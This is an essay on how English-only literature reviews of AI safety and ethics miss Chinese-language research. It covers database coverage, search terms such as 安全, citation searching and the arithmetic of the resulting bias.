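In *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019) of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, checked how much an English-language search might miss. They searched Scopus for AI terms in titles, abstracts and keywords, and for "machine learning" they found 4,365 articles with an author at a Chinese institution. When they searched CNKI for the equivalent Chinese term, they got 10,733 results, about two and a half times as many. They concluded that the English and Chinese literatures were roughly equal in size, a cautious reading of those numbers.

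The comparison shows that the Chinese-language literature on machine learning was far too large to ignore, but it doesn't give a reliable ratio. CNKI includes theses and other documents as well as journal articles, so some of the 10,733 results may be of kinds that Scopus doesn't index. A team that published the same research in both languages would appear in both totals. Ish and colleagues collected no citation data, so they had no measure of the papers' influence or quality. A single search term from 2019 provides very little evidence about AI safety, then or now.

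Daniel Chou of CSET made a more systematic comparison in *Counting AI Research* (2022). CSET had deliberately included CNKI in its merged corpus, alongside Web of Science, Dimensions, Microsoft Academic Graph, arXiv and Papers with Code, a website for machine learning research, so Chou could track AI publications with and without CNKI. According to CSET's summary, Chou concluded that China's lead in AI research output is greater than many English-language sources suggest.

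A year later, Schoeberl and colleagues used the same corpus and selected AI papers in several ways. A search of titles and abstracts for 104 English and 35 Chinese terms found 2.5 million papers, of which 44% had an author in China and 13% had one in the US, a ratio of about 3.4 to one. Among papers selected by a classifier that processed only English text, the shares were 38% for China and 14% for the US, or 2.7 to one.

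ETO's current data, which no longer draw on CNKI directly, give a ratio of only 1.8 to one for 2019 to 2024. One would expect a higher ratio in these later years, because China's output has grown much faster than that of the US. The loss of CNKI probably explains part of the difference, but perhaps not all of it, since ETO also stopped using Web of Science and Dimensions, and Schoeberl and colleagues left out papers with no recorded citation to or from another paper.

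### How foreign access narrowed

Automated collection of CNKI records seems to have broken down long before Chinese regulators restricted foreign subscribers. Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, studied papers from China that OpenAlex had labeled as English. Among those published between 2003 and 2011, 60% to 70% came from CNKI. The share fell to 34.7% for papers from 2014 and almost to zero for papers from 2016. Chinese researchers were not publishing less, since Scopus and Web of Science show steady growth in China's output over the same years.

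OpenAlex inherited most of its records from Microsoft Academic Graph, which closed in 2021. Zheng and colleagues suspect that CNKI tightened access for overseas users and that this stopped automated programs from collecting its records. They had no access to the internal systems of either database and describe their evidence as circumstantial. The dates are also approximate because they refer to when the papers were published, not when a program tried to collect them.

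In March 2023, China's internet regulator imposed new oversight requirements on parts of CNKI, according to the Council on East Asian Libraries' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023). From April 1, foreign subscribers could no longer download theses, conference proceedings and some other material. The stated reason was an audit of compliance with Chinese law on cross-border data, according to the California Digital Library's *Select CNKI resources undergo temporary suspension*. The main journal database stayed open, the South China Morning Post reported at the time.

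By April 2024, subscribers had regained much of this access and could again download master's theses, doctoral dissertations, conference proceedings and standards, according to an update to East View's *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023). A reviewer whose university library has the right subscription can therefore still get Chinese-language papers, including many theses.

Organizations that analyze millions of records need the data in bulk, so a subscription for reading articles one at a time is not enough. ETO writes that it and many other organizations outside China can no longer access Chinese sources that earlier versions of its corpus covered better. In its documentation for the Research Almanac, the online tool that contains its country tables, ETO blames "Chinese policies" without naming any. The corpus that Schoeberl and colleagues described in July 2023 still included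 CNKI data. CNKI was probably removed that November, when ETO announced new data sources. The ETO documentation now lists The Lens, arXiv, Papers with Code, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex as sources.

The loss affects people who have never heard of ETO, because other organizations republish its numbers. Our World in Data is a popular source of charts. In October 2025, its *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) described ETO's figures as covering "English- and Chinese-language scholarly publications". By the end of April 2026, its *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) instead limited the data to articles with an English title or abstract and warned that many Chinese journals were missing from the underlying sources.

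The old description was probably already out of date in October 2025, almost two years after ETO changed its sources, although the new wording could suggest that the Chinese data disappeared in 2026. Anyone who used the chart between the change of sources and the new wording could reasonably have believed that it included China's Chinese-language research.

### What Western databases hold

OpenAlex matters most here because ETO, Stanford HAI and Hung all use it, and because its developers wanted to include more research in languages other than English. Zhang and colleagues tested how well it covers the 1,987 core Chinese journals, using data from November 2024 and comparing it with Wanfang's records. They found 734 of the journals, or 37%, in OpenAlex. OpenAlex had 1.55 million articles from those journals, 24% of the roughly 6.45 million in Wanfang.

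The 24% covers only journals that OpenAlex includes at all. If the other journals publish as many articles on average, OpenAlex holds about 9% of the articles in China's core journals:

0.37 × 0.24 = 0.089

The true figure could be somewhat higher, because the included journals may be larger than the others, and because Zhang and colleagues found 192,108 further articles that OpenAlex had not linked to the right journal.

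Coverage varies by subject:

| Subject of journal | Core journals | Journals in OpenAlex | Articles in OpenAlex, for those journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and health | 253 | 64% | 19% |
| General natural sciences | 188 | 40% | 35% |
| Industrial technology | 446 | 34% | 27% |
| Politics and law | 66 | 15% | 18% |
| All subjects | 1,987 | 37% | 24% |

Chinese libraries classify computing under industrial technology, so that row is the closest to technical AI research. By the same calculation as before, OpenAlex would hold about 9% of the articles in industrial technology but only 3% of those in politics and law, which probably includes much of the writing on AI regulation.

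Recent Chinese research is harder to find in OpenAlex than older research. Coverage is highest for articles published around 2010, and more than 94% of the Chinese journal articles in OpenAlex were already in Microsoft Academic Graph. This is a particular problem for AI safety, because most research on large language models came out after coverage had declined. A reviewer searching OpenAlex can find thousands of Chinese articles from 2010 but miss most of those from the past few years.

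The records that do exist are often incomplete. Only 44% of them link the authors to an institution, so an analyst who counts papers by country would miss more than half. Just 7% include a list of references, so a reviewer who tries to find Chinese papers by snowballing will have no references to follow from most of them.

The evidence for Scopus and Web of Science is less direct. Zheng and colleagues compared how many papers from China were labeled as English in each of the three databases. From 2016, when OpenAlex had almost no new CNKI papers, its totals were nearly identical to those in Scopus and Web of Science, which had never shown the earlier surge that CNKI caused in OpenAlex. This suggests that Scopus and Web of Science contain little of what CNKI holds. Both select established journals, and Zheng and colleagues note that this selection favors publications in English.

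### Missing because of language or because of indexing

ETO counts an article as "English-language" if it has an English title or abstract. Many Chinese journals print an English abstract, so a Chinese-language paper can qualify. East View gives the example of a 2021 survey on AI in 5G networks, by researchers in Hangzhou and at the University of Plymouth in England. The full text is in Chinese, but the abstract and index entry are also available in English.

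OpenAlex guessed each paper's language from its title and abstract. Zheng and colleagues checked these language labels by reading samples of papers. Of the CNKI papers labeled as English from seven years between 2000 and 2016, 99% were in Chinese. Among papers from China that had not come from CNKI, 43 of 898 (about 5%) were in Chinese.

Many AI papers have titles or abstracts with both Chinese and English text. The keyword search by Schoeberl and colleagues found about 2.5 million AI papers, of which 96% had English text in the title or abstract and 26% had Chinese text. These shares add up to 122%, so at least 22% of the papers (about 550,000) had both. That is at least 85% of the papers with any Chinese text. At most 4% of all the papers (about 100,000) had no English in the title or abstract.

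A filter for English text would therefore have removed no more than about 15% of the AI papers with Chinese text in CSET's old corpus. The loss of CNKI could remove any of its papers that no other database holds, including those with English abstracts. Poor indexing probably hides more Chinese AI papers than a lack of English text does.

The 15% may be too low for Chinese AI research as a whole. The search used three times as many English terms as Chinese ones, which made papers with English text easier to find. CSET had also removed papers without citation links, which Chinese-language articles often lack. But Zhang and colleagues also found that English text was common. Nearly 90% of the Chinese journal articles they could match between OpenAlex and Wanfang had an English title, a higher share than Amano and colleagues found for conservation documents in Spanish or Japanese. However, a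 Western database had already picked up these Chinese articles, so they may have been more likely than others to have English titles.

How a reviewer could find a missing paper depends on why it was missed. The invented triage study from Chengdu is only in CNKI, so a reviewer could find it by searching there in English if it has an English abstract. If it were instead in OpenAlex with only a Chinese title, the reviewer would need Chinese search terms but no new database.

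Reviewers also cannot rely on a database's language labels to find such papers. All the articles that Zhang and colleagues examined came from journals that publish in Chinese, but among those with a language label, OpenAlex listed 92% as English and 5% as Chinese. Filtering for Chinese would have missed nearly all of them, and reviewers who filtered for English would have unknowingly included Chinese papers. OpenAlex has since improved its language detection, but this does not add the journals missing from its database.

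## How AI safety reviews search for papers and which ones they leave out

Reviewers could make up for the gaps in Western databases by also searching Chinese ones, but many exclude Chinese-language papers from the start. In four of seven reviews of AI safety, ethics and risk from 2019 to 2026, the reviewers excluded papers by language. In two others, they stated no language rule but relied on sources that hold little in Chinese. The seventh is a report that experts wrote for governments, and their account of how they wrote it does not describe a repeatable search.

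### Seven reviews and where the reviewers looked

In the oldest of the seven reviews, *Artificial Intelligence*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared 84 ethics guidelines from companies, governments and other organizations to see whether they agreed on what makes AI ethical. *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 16 journal articles about AI that would match or exceed human intelligence. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected published classifications of AI risks. It grew from 43 documents to 74 by the end of 2025, and the 1,725 risks extracted from them are in a public database at MIT. *AI Risk* (2026) reviewed 81 texts on how people understand and study the risks of AI.

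The remaining three are Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 2025 systematic review, *AI Safety for Everyone*; their 2026 map of AI safety and AI ethics; and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote for governments.

| Review | Where the reviewers looked | Search language | Language rule | Documents included | Language named as a limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
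| Jobin and colleagues, 2019 | Google, four web pages listing guidelines, citations | English | English, German, French, Italian or Greek | 84 | Yes |
| McLean and colleagues, 2021 | Scopus, Web of Science, ACM, reference lists | English | English only | 16 | Not in the abstract |
| Slattery and colleagues, 2024 | Scopus, seven preprint servers, citations, experts | English | English only | 74 | No |
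| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | Web of Science, Scopus, citations | English | None stated | 383 | No |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026 | Two conferences, the 383 papers above, 35 labs, individual researchers | No new keyword search | None stated | About 3,550 | No |
| *AI Risk*, 2026 | Databases, plus texts added by hand | Not given in the supplement | English full text only | 81 | Not in the supplement |
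| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | No search described | Not applicable | None stated | No fixed set | Not in the introduction |

"None stated" means that the reviewers gave no rule about language. Reviewers who give no rule do not necessarily accept papers in every language, as Jackson and Kuriyama showed when they checked medical reviews.

### What the language rules exclude

Slattery and colleagues limited their Scopus search to records labeled as English. They also required every other document to be in English, however they found it.

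Because the filter works inside the database, the team never saw the records it removed. Their flow diagram starts with 17,288 records and gives reasons for later exclusions, such as a focus on a single kind of risk. It doesn't show how many documents the language filter removed, and the team could not have counted them without running the search again without the filter. McLean and colleagues also filtered for English, so they have the same problem.

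Removing the filter would probably have changed Slattery and colleagues' results little, since Scopus holds few of the Chinese-language papers in CNKI. The condition on other documents could matter more, because only 21 of the 74 came from the database search. Another 13 came from citations, and experts recommended the remaining 40. If an expert in Beijing had recommended a Chinese government framework, the team would have had to reject it.

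Rules about the type of document can also keep out research from China. McLean and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed journal articles, not conference papers or arXiv preprints. Chinese AI researchers rely heavily on both, so this rule may have excluded more of their research than the language rule did. Slattery and colleagues left out theses because pilot searches suggested that theses would add many results but few relevant ones. If they ran those searches in English, they learned little about the theses in CNKI.

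*AI Risk* accepted conference papers and book chapters to reduce publication bias. It also added 14 texts by hand, five of which met its criteria, to reduce indexing bias, which arises when databases lack relevant works. But it required the full text to be in English, so adding works by hand could not correct for language bias.

Eleven of the 81 texts in this review mention the EU's AI Act in their titles. Other titles mention Sweden, Germany, South Korea, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates, but none mentions China. Titles are only a rough guide to what the review covers, and the language rule can't fully explain China's absence because people also write about Chinese AI regulation in English. But much of the legal debate within China probably takes place in Chinese law journals, which the reviewers could not have included.

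Jobin and colleagues were more open to other languages. They accepted documents in five, presumably the ones they could read, and their list includes French and Italian titles. But they searched Google only with English phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", so they were more likely to find a German document if it had some English text or if a web page they checked listed it. Four of their documents came from Japan, including a government report that they cite in an unofficial translation, so a Chinese document with an English translation would also have qualified.

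None of the 84 documents came from an issuer in China. The review can't show whether this is because few Chinese guidelines existed when the search closed in April 2019 or because the team didn't find them. Jobin and colleagues warn that a language bias "may have skewed our corpus towards English results". They also note that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia are underrepresented, but do not mention China.

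### Restrictions without a rule

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh set no language rule for *AI Safety for Everyone*, but their choice of databases and search words restricted the review to English in practice. They do not mention papers in other languages in their discussion of limitations, which is otherwise quite thorough. They note that their search dates from November 2023, that it leaves out most preprints, and that their own judgment affected how they labeled papers. They also regret leaving out online forums such as LessWrong, where parts of the AI safety community discuss research.

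Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh built their 2026 map from sources they chose, without a new keyword search, so their choice of sources determined which papers it included. The ethics half contains every paper from two English-language conferences. For the safety half, they started with the 383 papers from the earlier review and added 1,397 by 35 labs and some individual researchers. They chose these labs and researchers from references in previous work.

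Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list only one Chinese institution among their labs, Tsinghua University, although Concordia AI had already identified 11 key research groups in its 2024 report. Papers by other Chinese researchers may still have entered through the earlier review, the conferences or the list of individuals. Chinese groups that work on frontier models publish largely in English, so adding more of them would not have required reading Chinese. The missing papers would be like the invented one from Hangzhou, which few people abroad had cited. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their choice of labs may have introduced selection bias, but they don't discuss countries or languages.

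Bengio and colleagues describe how they drafted their report and how outside experts reviewed it, but their description includes no databases or search terms. They used evidence published before December 2025. Some of the people involved could have brought in Chinese-language research. China nominated a member of the advisory panel, two of the senior advisers are at Tsinghua, and one of the writers works at Concordia AI. Five of the twelve language systems listed as examples in the report are Chinese, but none of the 18 companies that reviewed it is. Readers can't tell whether anyone looked for Chinese-language studies on a given risk, so they can't treat a gap in the evidence as proof that no such study exists.

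Screening software can also restrict a review. Slattery and colleagues used ASReview, a program that learns from reviewers' decisions and shows them the most promising records next. Two people screened separately and stopped after meeting several conditions, including that the last 50 records contained nothing relevant. As a result, nobody read 9,343 of the 17,288 records.

The team's first model compares records by the words they contain. A record with only a Chinese title shares no words with the English records that reviewers have marked as relevant, so such a model would probably rank it near the bottom, where nobody looks. Reviewers who dropped the English filter but kept the software could therefore still miss these papers. Even among English records, the ranking nearly missed one of four papers that the team knew to be important. It was several thousand records further down, which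 the team blamed on a bug. When they switched to a model that compares records by meaning, each of them found the paper within the first two records.

### Searching for 安全

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both "safety" and "security". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing about AI, uses both words, as in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, which discusses a report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. But someone who writes an English abstract for a Chinese journal will usually pick one word, and if it is "security", a search for "AI safety" won't find the paper.

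Suppose there are five papers. The first four have English abstracts that mention artificial intelligence and models, but any safety terms appear only in their titles. The fifth has no English text. One reviewer searches for the exact phrases "AI safety" or "AI alignment". Another uses the search string from *AI Safety for Everyone*, which matches any word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align".

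| Chinese title | English title | "AI safety" or "AI alignment" | String from *AI Safety for Everyone* | Chinese term that finds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 人工智能模型安全评测 | Security Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Models | Missed | Missed | 安全 (safety, security) |
| 大模型价值对齐研究 | Research on Value Alignment of Large Models | Missed | Found | 对齐 (alignment) |
| 可信人工智能评估方法 | Methods for Assessing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence | Missed | Missed | 可信 (trustworthy) |
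| 生成式人工智能可控性研究 | Research on the Controllability of Generative Artificial Intelligence | Missed | Missed | 可控 (controllable) |
| 人工智能安全治理研究 | None | Missed | Missed | 安全 (safety, security) |

The exact phrases find none of the papers, and the longer string finds only one. A reviewer with access to a Chinese database could find all five with this query:

(人工智能 OR 大模型) AND (安全 OR 对齐 OR 可信 OR 可控)

The first pair of terms means "artificial intelligence" and "large model".

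Only some of these omissions have to do with the Chinese language. A search for the exact phrases would also miss an American paper about "value alignment" or "trustworthy AI". The word 安全 adds a separate problem because an author can translate it correctly but use a term that the search doesn't include. This also affects papers that Chinese authors write entirely in English.

The Chinese query would also return many irrelevant papers. 安全 appears in studies of workplace safety and network security, so the query would match a paper on using AI to spot miners without helmets. Researchers use 对齐 for matching images with captions, 可信 for trusted computing hardware, and 可控 for image generators that follow detailed instructions. English search terms are ambiguous too, but a reviewer who can't read Chinese would need translations to discard the irrelevant papers that have no English abstract.

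Adding "security" to an English search would help find the first paper in the table. How many extra papers reviewers would have to screen depends on the rest of the search. McLean and colleagues included "security" and got only 136 records from three databases because they combined it with rare terms such as "artificial superintelligence". If Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh had added it to their search, which covered all of machine learning, they would also have had to screen papers on spam filters, malware detection and other uses of AI in computer security.

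The problem largely doesn't arise for some topics. Slattery and colleagues searched for "risk", "harm" or "hazard", together with terms for AI and for frameworks or reviews. "Risk" has a straightforward Chinese equivalent, 风险, so an author's choice between "safety" and "security" would not affect whether their search found a paper.

Some Chinese terms correspond closely to English ones. Ding translates 价值对齐失效, a phrase from the CAICT report, as "value alignment lapses". A reviewer who searched for 对齐 would therefore find Chinese discussions of what English-speaking researchers call misalignment. But the search would miss some papers, since an author might describe the same failure as a loss of control.

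### Why following citations repeats the gap

In snowballing, reviewers use the papers they have included to find others. They go through the reference lists of those papers in a backward search and look for later papers that cite them in a forward search. Snowballing can contribute a large share of the papers in a review. It supplied 5 of the 16 articles in McLean and colleagues, 13 of the first 43 documents in Slattery and colleagues, and 17 of the 84 in Jobin and colleagues.

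The CAICT report shows why the direction of a citation search matters. Its four authors have ties to CAICT, an industry alliance and two government ministries. According to ChinAI, the report cites JailbreakRadar, a working paper by researchers at a German cybersecurity center. A reviewer starting from JailbreakRadar would not find the CAICT report through a backward search, because the report came later and reference lists contain earlier work. A forward search could find it, but only if the reviewer's index includes the report and has recorded its references. Chinese-language documents often don't meet these conditions. Zhang and colleagues found that few OpenAlex records for Chinese journal articles include a reference list.

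CAICT also cites Stanford's AI Index and an international list of security flaws in language models, so it clearly follows research published in English. If researchers abroad do not read Chinese-language work as much, most citations between the two literatures will run from Chinese documents to English ones, and backward searches from English papers will find very little in Chinese.

Excluding documents by language makes this worse because it also cuts short the citation search. Slattery and colleagues followed citations only to and from documents they had included. If a citation had led them to a Chinese-language framework, they would have excluded it and not checked its references, so this search would have missed any other Chinese frameworks listed there, even those with English versions.

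Jobin and colleagues followed citations until they found no new documents. This is good practice, but it shows only that they had found all the documents connected to the ones they started with. The search could have missed an entire group of Chinese guidelines that cited mainly each other.

Snowballing can also miss Chinese papers written in English if researchers have a home bias in citation, meaning that they cite work from their own country more often than its share of the literature would predict. ETO's figure of 12% for China's share of AI safety articles can illustrate the effect. With no home bias, and if the papers were otherwise similar, one would expect roughly 12% of the references to safety articles in American papers to go to Chinese ones. Suppose the true figure were 4%. A backward search from American papers would then come across Chinese papers at a third of the expected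 rate:

4 ÷ 12 = 0.33

The 4% is invented, because the citation totals from ETO and Stanford HAI don't separate domestic citations from foreign ones. A proper estimate would also have to compare papers of similar quality on similar subjects, since researchers may cite Chinese papers less often because they work on different problems.

The list of labs in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 map draws on earlier references and includes only one Chinese institution. This is consistent with home bias in AI safety, but it is weak evidence, because those references may have omitted Chinese groups or been written before many of those groups worked on safety.

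Asking experts has a similar weakness if they all belong to the same network. Slattery and colleagues sent their preliminary list of documents to the people who wrote them, and to other experts, and asked what was missing. The documents were all in English, so their writers were well placed to notice a missing English framework but may not have known of any in Chinese.

### Reasons for restricting a review to English

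Slattery and colleagues say they included only English documents because they lacked the resources to retrieve and translate others. Reviewers might also argue that they can't judge the quality of research they can't read, or that leading AI research appears in English anyway.

The cost of including Chinese papers depends heavily on how many the reviewers need to read in full. Reviewers can often screen these papers without knowing Chinese, because most seem to have an English title or abstract, but translating the full texts is expensive. Slattery and colleagues screened 7,945 records and read 91 documents in full, or 1.1%. At that rate, adding 1,000 Chinese records would have given them about 11 more documents to read. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept about one paper in seven and labeled each one after reading it, so 1,000 more records would have meant about 140 more papers to read and label.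 Cost is therefore a much stronger reason to leave Chinese papers out of a broad survey of the field than out of a review with a narrow question.

These figures don't cover everything the reviewers would need, including a subscription to a Chinese database and someone to design the search. Slattery and colleagues had two people screen every title and abstract they considered, so they would also have needed two readers of Chinese to treat records without English text the same way.

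The translator would also need to know the field. Slattery and colleagues recorded each risk in the original authors' words and sorted the risks into seven domains. One domain includes security and another includes the safety of AI systems. The Chinese word 安全 can mean either "security" or "safety", so a translator's choice between them could affect which domain a risk was placed in.

A limited budget doesn't explain why a team would leave language out of its discussion of limitations. Slattery and colleagues also saved time by using software to decide which records not to read. They explained in detail both that decision and their rules for when to stop screening, which are meant to find 95% of the relevant records. They give no similar estimate of what they missed by excluding other languages.

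Concerns about quality give reviewers some reason to leave out Chinese-language papers. A study's methods are hard to assess through a translation, and reviewers who don't know Chinese journals can't easily tell which ones have high standards. But they could accept only papers from journals in the rankings that Chinese institutions use. These concerns also apply to some reviews more than others. McLean and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed journal articles, so they would have had to find out how each Chinese journal reviews its papers. Slattery and colleagues included 26 preprints and 15 reports, which together make up 55% of their documents. Because they accepted so much English-language work without peer review, doubts about peer review would be a weak reason for them to reject Chinese papers.

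Schoeberl and colleagues' figures for top conferences support the claim that leading AI research appears in English, at least for technical work on frontier models. A review of new attacks on language models could probably leave out Chinese-language papers without losing much if it included conference papers and preprints. McLean and colleagues excluded both, so they could not have relied on this argument.

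The claim is much weaker for policy, regulation and the use of AI in particular industries, where authors often write for readers in China. English readers learned about the CAICT report from a newsletter whose subscribers had voted for Ding to translate it. Several of the seven reviews cover some material of this kind. Jobin and colleagues studied guidelines from governments and companies, many of the texts in *AI Risk* are about regulation, and Slattery and colleagues accept reports that classify the risks of AI. In these reviews, an English-only search is more likely to leave out documents that have no English equivalent.

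## How leaving out a language can change a review's conclusion

Leaving out Chinese-language papers biases a review only if those papers differ from the included ones in whatever the reviewers are measuring. The size of the error depends on how different they are, how much of the literature they make up, and what kind of conclusion the review draws. An average over many studies may barely change if a fifth of them are left out, but a single missing paper can disprove the claim that nobody has studied a subject.

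### When missing papers cause bias

Page, Sterne and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating and dealing with publication bias and other reporting biases in meta-analyses*, describe an invented city, Melstol, whose residents vote narrowly to ban cheering at the football stadium. Journalists then discover that officials withheld ballots from 10% of the electorate, in an area where most people opposed the ban. A recount with the missing votes overturns the result. Suppose that 52% of the votes in the original count were for the ban, but only 20% of the missing ones. Support in the whole city would then be 48.8%:

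0.9 × 52 + 0.1 × 20 = 48.8

If the missing area had split 52 to 48 like everyone else, the ban would have passed anyway.

Konno, Akasaka and colleagues (2020) argue in *Ignoring non‐English‐language studies may bias ecological meta‐analyses* that a meta-analysis should include a random subset of all relevant studies. This is slightly stricter than necessary, since the included studies only need to match the missing ones on the question being asked. Suppose Chinese-language studies of a safeguard find the same average benefit as English ones, but mostly test it in hospitals. Leaving them out wouldn't bias an estimate of the average benefit, but it would bias a review of where researchers have tested it.

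Leaving out a language makes a review's estimate less precise, even if it doesn't bias it. The standard error measures how far chance is likely to move an estimate. If all the studies are the same size, it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of studies, so losing a fifth of them raises it by about 12% (1 ÷ √0.8 ≈ 1.118). Adding more English studies would restore the lost precision but would not remove a bias caused by leaving out the other language.

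A large sample can still give the wrong answer if it is unrepresentative. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found that a survey on Facebook with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of American adults with a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses a week was 14 points too high. A review of hundreds of papers in English can be wrong for the same reason if it leaves out papers in other languages.

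### How to calculate the error in a pooled effect

Let w be the share of the total weight that the omitted studies would have in a complete review. Let θ_E be the average result of the included studies, all in English, and θ_N the average result of the omitted ones. The complete estimate is the weighted average of the two:

θ_all = (1 − w)θ_E + wθ_N

Subtracting this from the English-only estimate gives the error:

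θ_E − θ_all = w(θ_E − θ_N)

Suppose a safeguard reduces the share of harmful answers from a chatbot by 40 percentage points in English-language studies and by 25 points in studies in other languages, which would have 20% of the weight in a complete review. The complete estimate is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 25 = 37 points, so the English-only estimate is 3 points too high. The formula gives the same difference, 0.2 × (40 − 25) = 3.

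The error doubles if either the weight or the difference doubles:

| Weight of omitted studies | Results differ by 5 points | By 15 points | By 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 20% | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

A meta-analysis usually gives larger studies more weight, so a language's share of the weight can differ from its share of the studies. Suppose a fifth of the studies are in Chinese and each is half the size of an English one. If weight is proportional to size, the Chinese studies have only 11% of the weight, and the error from leaving them out falls from 3 points to 1.7. Many reviewers use a random-effects model, which allows for real differences between studies. When those differences are large, the model weights studies almost equally, so small studies count for more.

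Reviewers can sometimes correct the error without the missing papers, depending on why the results differ. Konno and colleagues distinguish between differences in what researchers studied and differences in the results they obtained. Suppose the safeguard achieves 45 points on large models and 20 on small ones, in any language. If 80% of the English studies used large models, their average is 40 points. If only 20% of the other studies did, their average is 25. The whole gap comes from the choice of models, so reviewers who reported large and small models separately would get both figures right from the English studies alone. This method fails if no English study used small models, or if researchers chose which language to publish in based on their results, because then results would differ between languages even for models of the same size.

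Page, Sterne and colleagues point out in *ROB-ME*, a tool for judging the risk of bias from missing evidence, that leaving out studies can also hide how much results vary. If all the English results are close to 40, readers may expect the safeguard to work about equally well everywhere. A list of results from other languages might have shown them that it doesn't.

Survey researchers use an equivalent formula. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) gives the error as the product of three terms: the correlation between people's answers and whether they are in the sample, a measure of how much of the population is missing, and the spread of the answers. Reinhart and Tibshirani object in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that the framework applies only to estimates of a single population figure and does not allow for measurement error. Both objections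 apply here. Most AI safety reviewers don't estimate a pooled effect, and if Chinese and American teams define a harmful answer differently, some of the 15-point gap may come from the definitions rather than the safeguard.

### Shares of a field

Reviewers who map a field often report shares, such as "most safety research is about robustness". A share is also an average, in which each paper counts as one if it is on the topic and zero if it isn't, so the same formula applies, with w as the fraction of papers left out.

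Suppose a review includes only English papers, finds that 54% of them are about robustness, and concludes that most AI safety papers are about robustness. If the review is missing a fifth of all papers, and 30% of the missing ones are about robustness, the true share is 0.8 × 54 + 0.2 × 30 = 49.2%. The error is less than 5 points, but it makes the conclusion false. If the English share had been 80%, the same missing papers would have lowered it to 70%, and the conclusion would still have been correct. Missing papers can also change the ranking of two topics when their shares are close.

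### Claims that nobody has studied something

A claim of absence has no such margin, because one paper is enough to refute it. Suppose that k studies on a topic exist and that a search misses each one with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it misses all of them is p × p × … × p, or pᵏ. This falls quickly as k rises:

| Chance of missing each study | One study exists | Two studies | Five studies | Ten studies |
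|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 0.03% | Under 0.001% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 88% | 88% | 77% | 53% | 28% |

*Local Literature Bias in Genetic Epidemiology* (Pan, Trikalinos and colleagues, 2005) found 161 studies from China on links between particular genes and diseases. Of these, 141 (88%) were not in PubMed, the main international index of medical research. The missing share is only 30% when the 309 comparison studies from elsewhere are included. A PubMed search can therefore be fairly reliable for topics studied all over the world and very unreliable for topics studied mainly in China.

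When a review misses studies, it is most likely to report a false gap, meaning a topic wrongly listed as unstudied, where little research exists. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 narrow topics, of which 40 have no studies, 30 have one each, and 30 have five each. With a 20% chance of missing any study, the reviewer would report about 46 gaps, of which six would be false. Practically all the false gaps would be topics with a single study, and a funder might pay to repeat that work.

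The calculation understates the risk because missing studies tend to cluster. In one of the meta-analyses that Konno and colleagues examined, on what happens to wildlife when farmers abandon rice fields, all 13 estimates for amphibians and fish came from studies in Japanese, so an English-only reviewer would have found nothing on either group. In the extreme case, everyone who studies a topic publishes in the same language, so a search finds either all the studies or none, and the chance of missing all five studies is 20% instead of 0.03%.

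### Claims of consensus

Whether a missing document can refute a claim of consensus depends on what the reviewers mean by "consensus". If they mean that no document disagrees, they are making another claim of absence, and one dissenting document refutes it. If they mean that a large majority agrees, the claim depends on the share of documents that agree. Suppose that 45 of 50 English guidelines, or 90%, endorse a principle. If the reviewers missed 12 guidelines in other languages, only three of which endorse it, the true share would be 48 of 62, or 77%, which some people would still call a consensus.

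The percentage of guidelines that agree doesn't show whether their writers reached their views separately. Agreement is weaker evidence of consensus if they read and cited one another. Pan and colleagues make a similar point about genetics, arguing that pressure to confirm earlier findings destroys the independence that makes confirmation valuable. Fifty English guidelines from closely connected organizations may provide little more evidence than a few. Guidelines written in another language, for other readers, would be a better test of whether the agreement is general, but an English-only review leaves them out. For example, none of the 84 ethics guidelines that Jobin and colleagues compared came from an issuer in China, so agreement among them could not show that Chinese institutions agreed.

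### Why the direction is hard to predict

There are good reasons to expect English-only reviews to err in both directions, so readers can't correct for the missing literature by adjusting every conclusion the same way.

Researchers may send their most striking results to international journals and the rest to local ones. Egger, Zellweger-Zähner and colleagues (1997), in *Language bias in randomised controlled trials published in English and German*, found support for this idea in pairs of medical trials by the same authors. Konno and colleagues suggest that researchers may expect English-language journals to reject weak results, and that better-funded groups can more easily pay for English proofreading. If null results, which show no effect, appear mainly in local journals, English-only estimates are too high, and adding the local literature brings them closer to the truth.

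If local journals publish almost nothing but positive results, however, adding their studies would raise the estimate and move it further from the truth. *Do certain countries produce only positive results?* (1998) looked for this pattern in medical trials from China, Japan, Russia and Taiwan. The formula doesn't show this error, because it measures the distance from the average of all published studies, which may itself be wrong.

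Both processes can happen at the same time, and Pan and colleagues found signs of this in Chinese genetics. Suppose that a treatment's true effect is 20 points. Fifty foreign studies average 22. Thirty Chinese studies have been published, all with inflated results because nobody published the disappointing ones. The five most striking appear in English and average 38, and the other 25 appear in Chinese and average 30. If all the studies have equal weight, the English-only estimate is 23.5 and the complete one is 25.5. The English-only estimate is closer to the true effect, even though the English papers from China are the most exaggerated.

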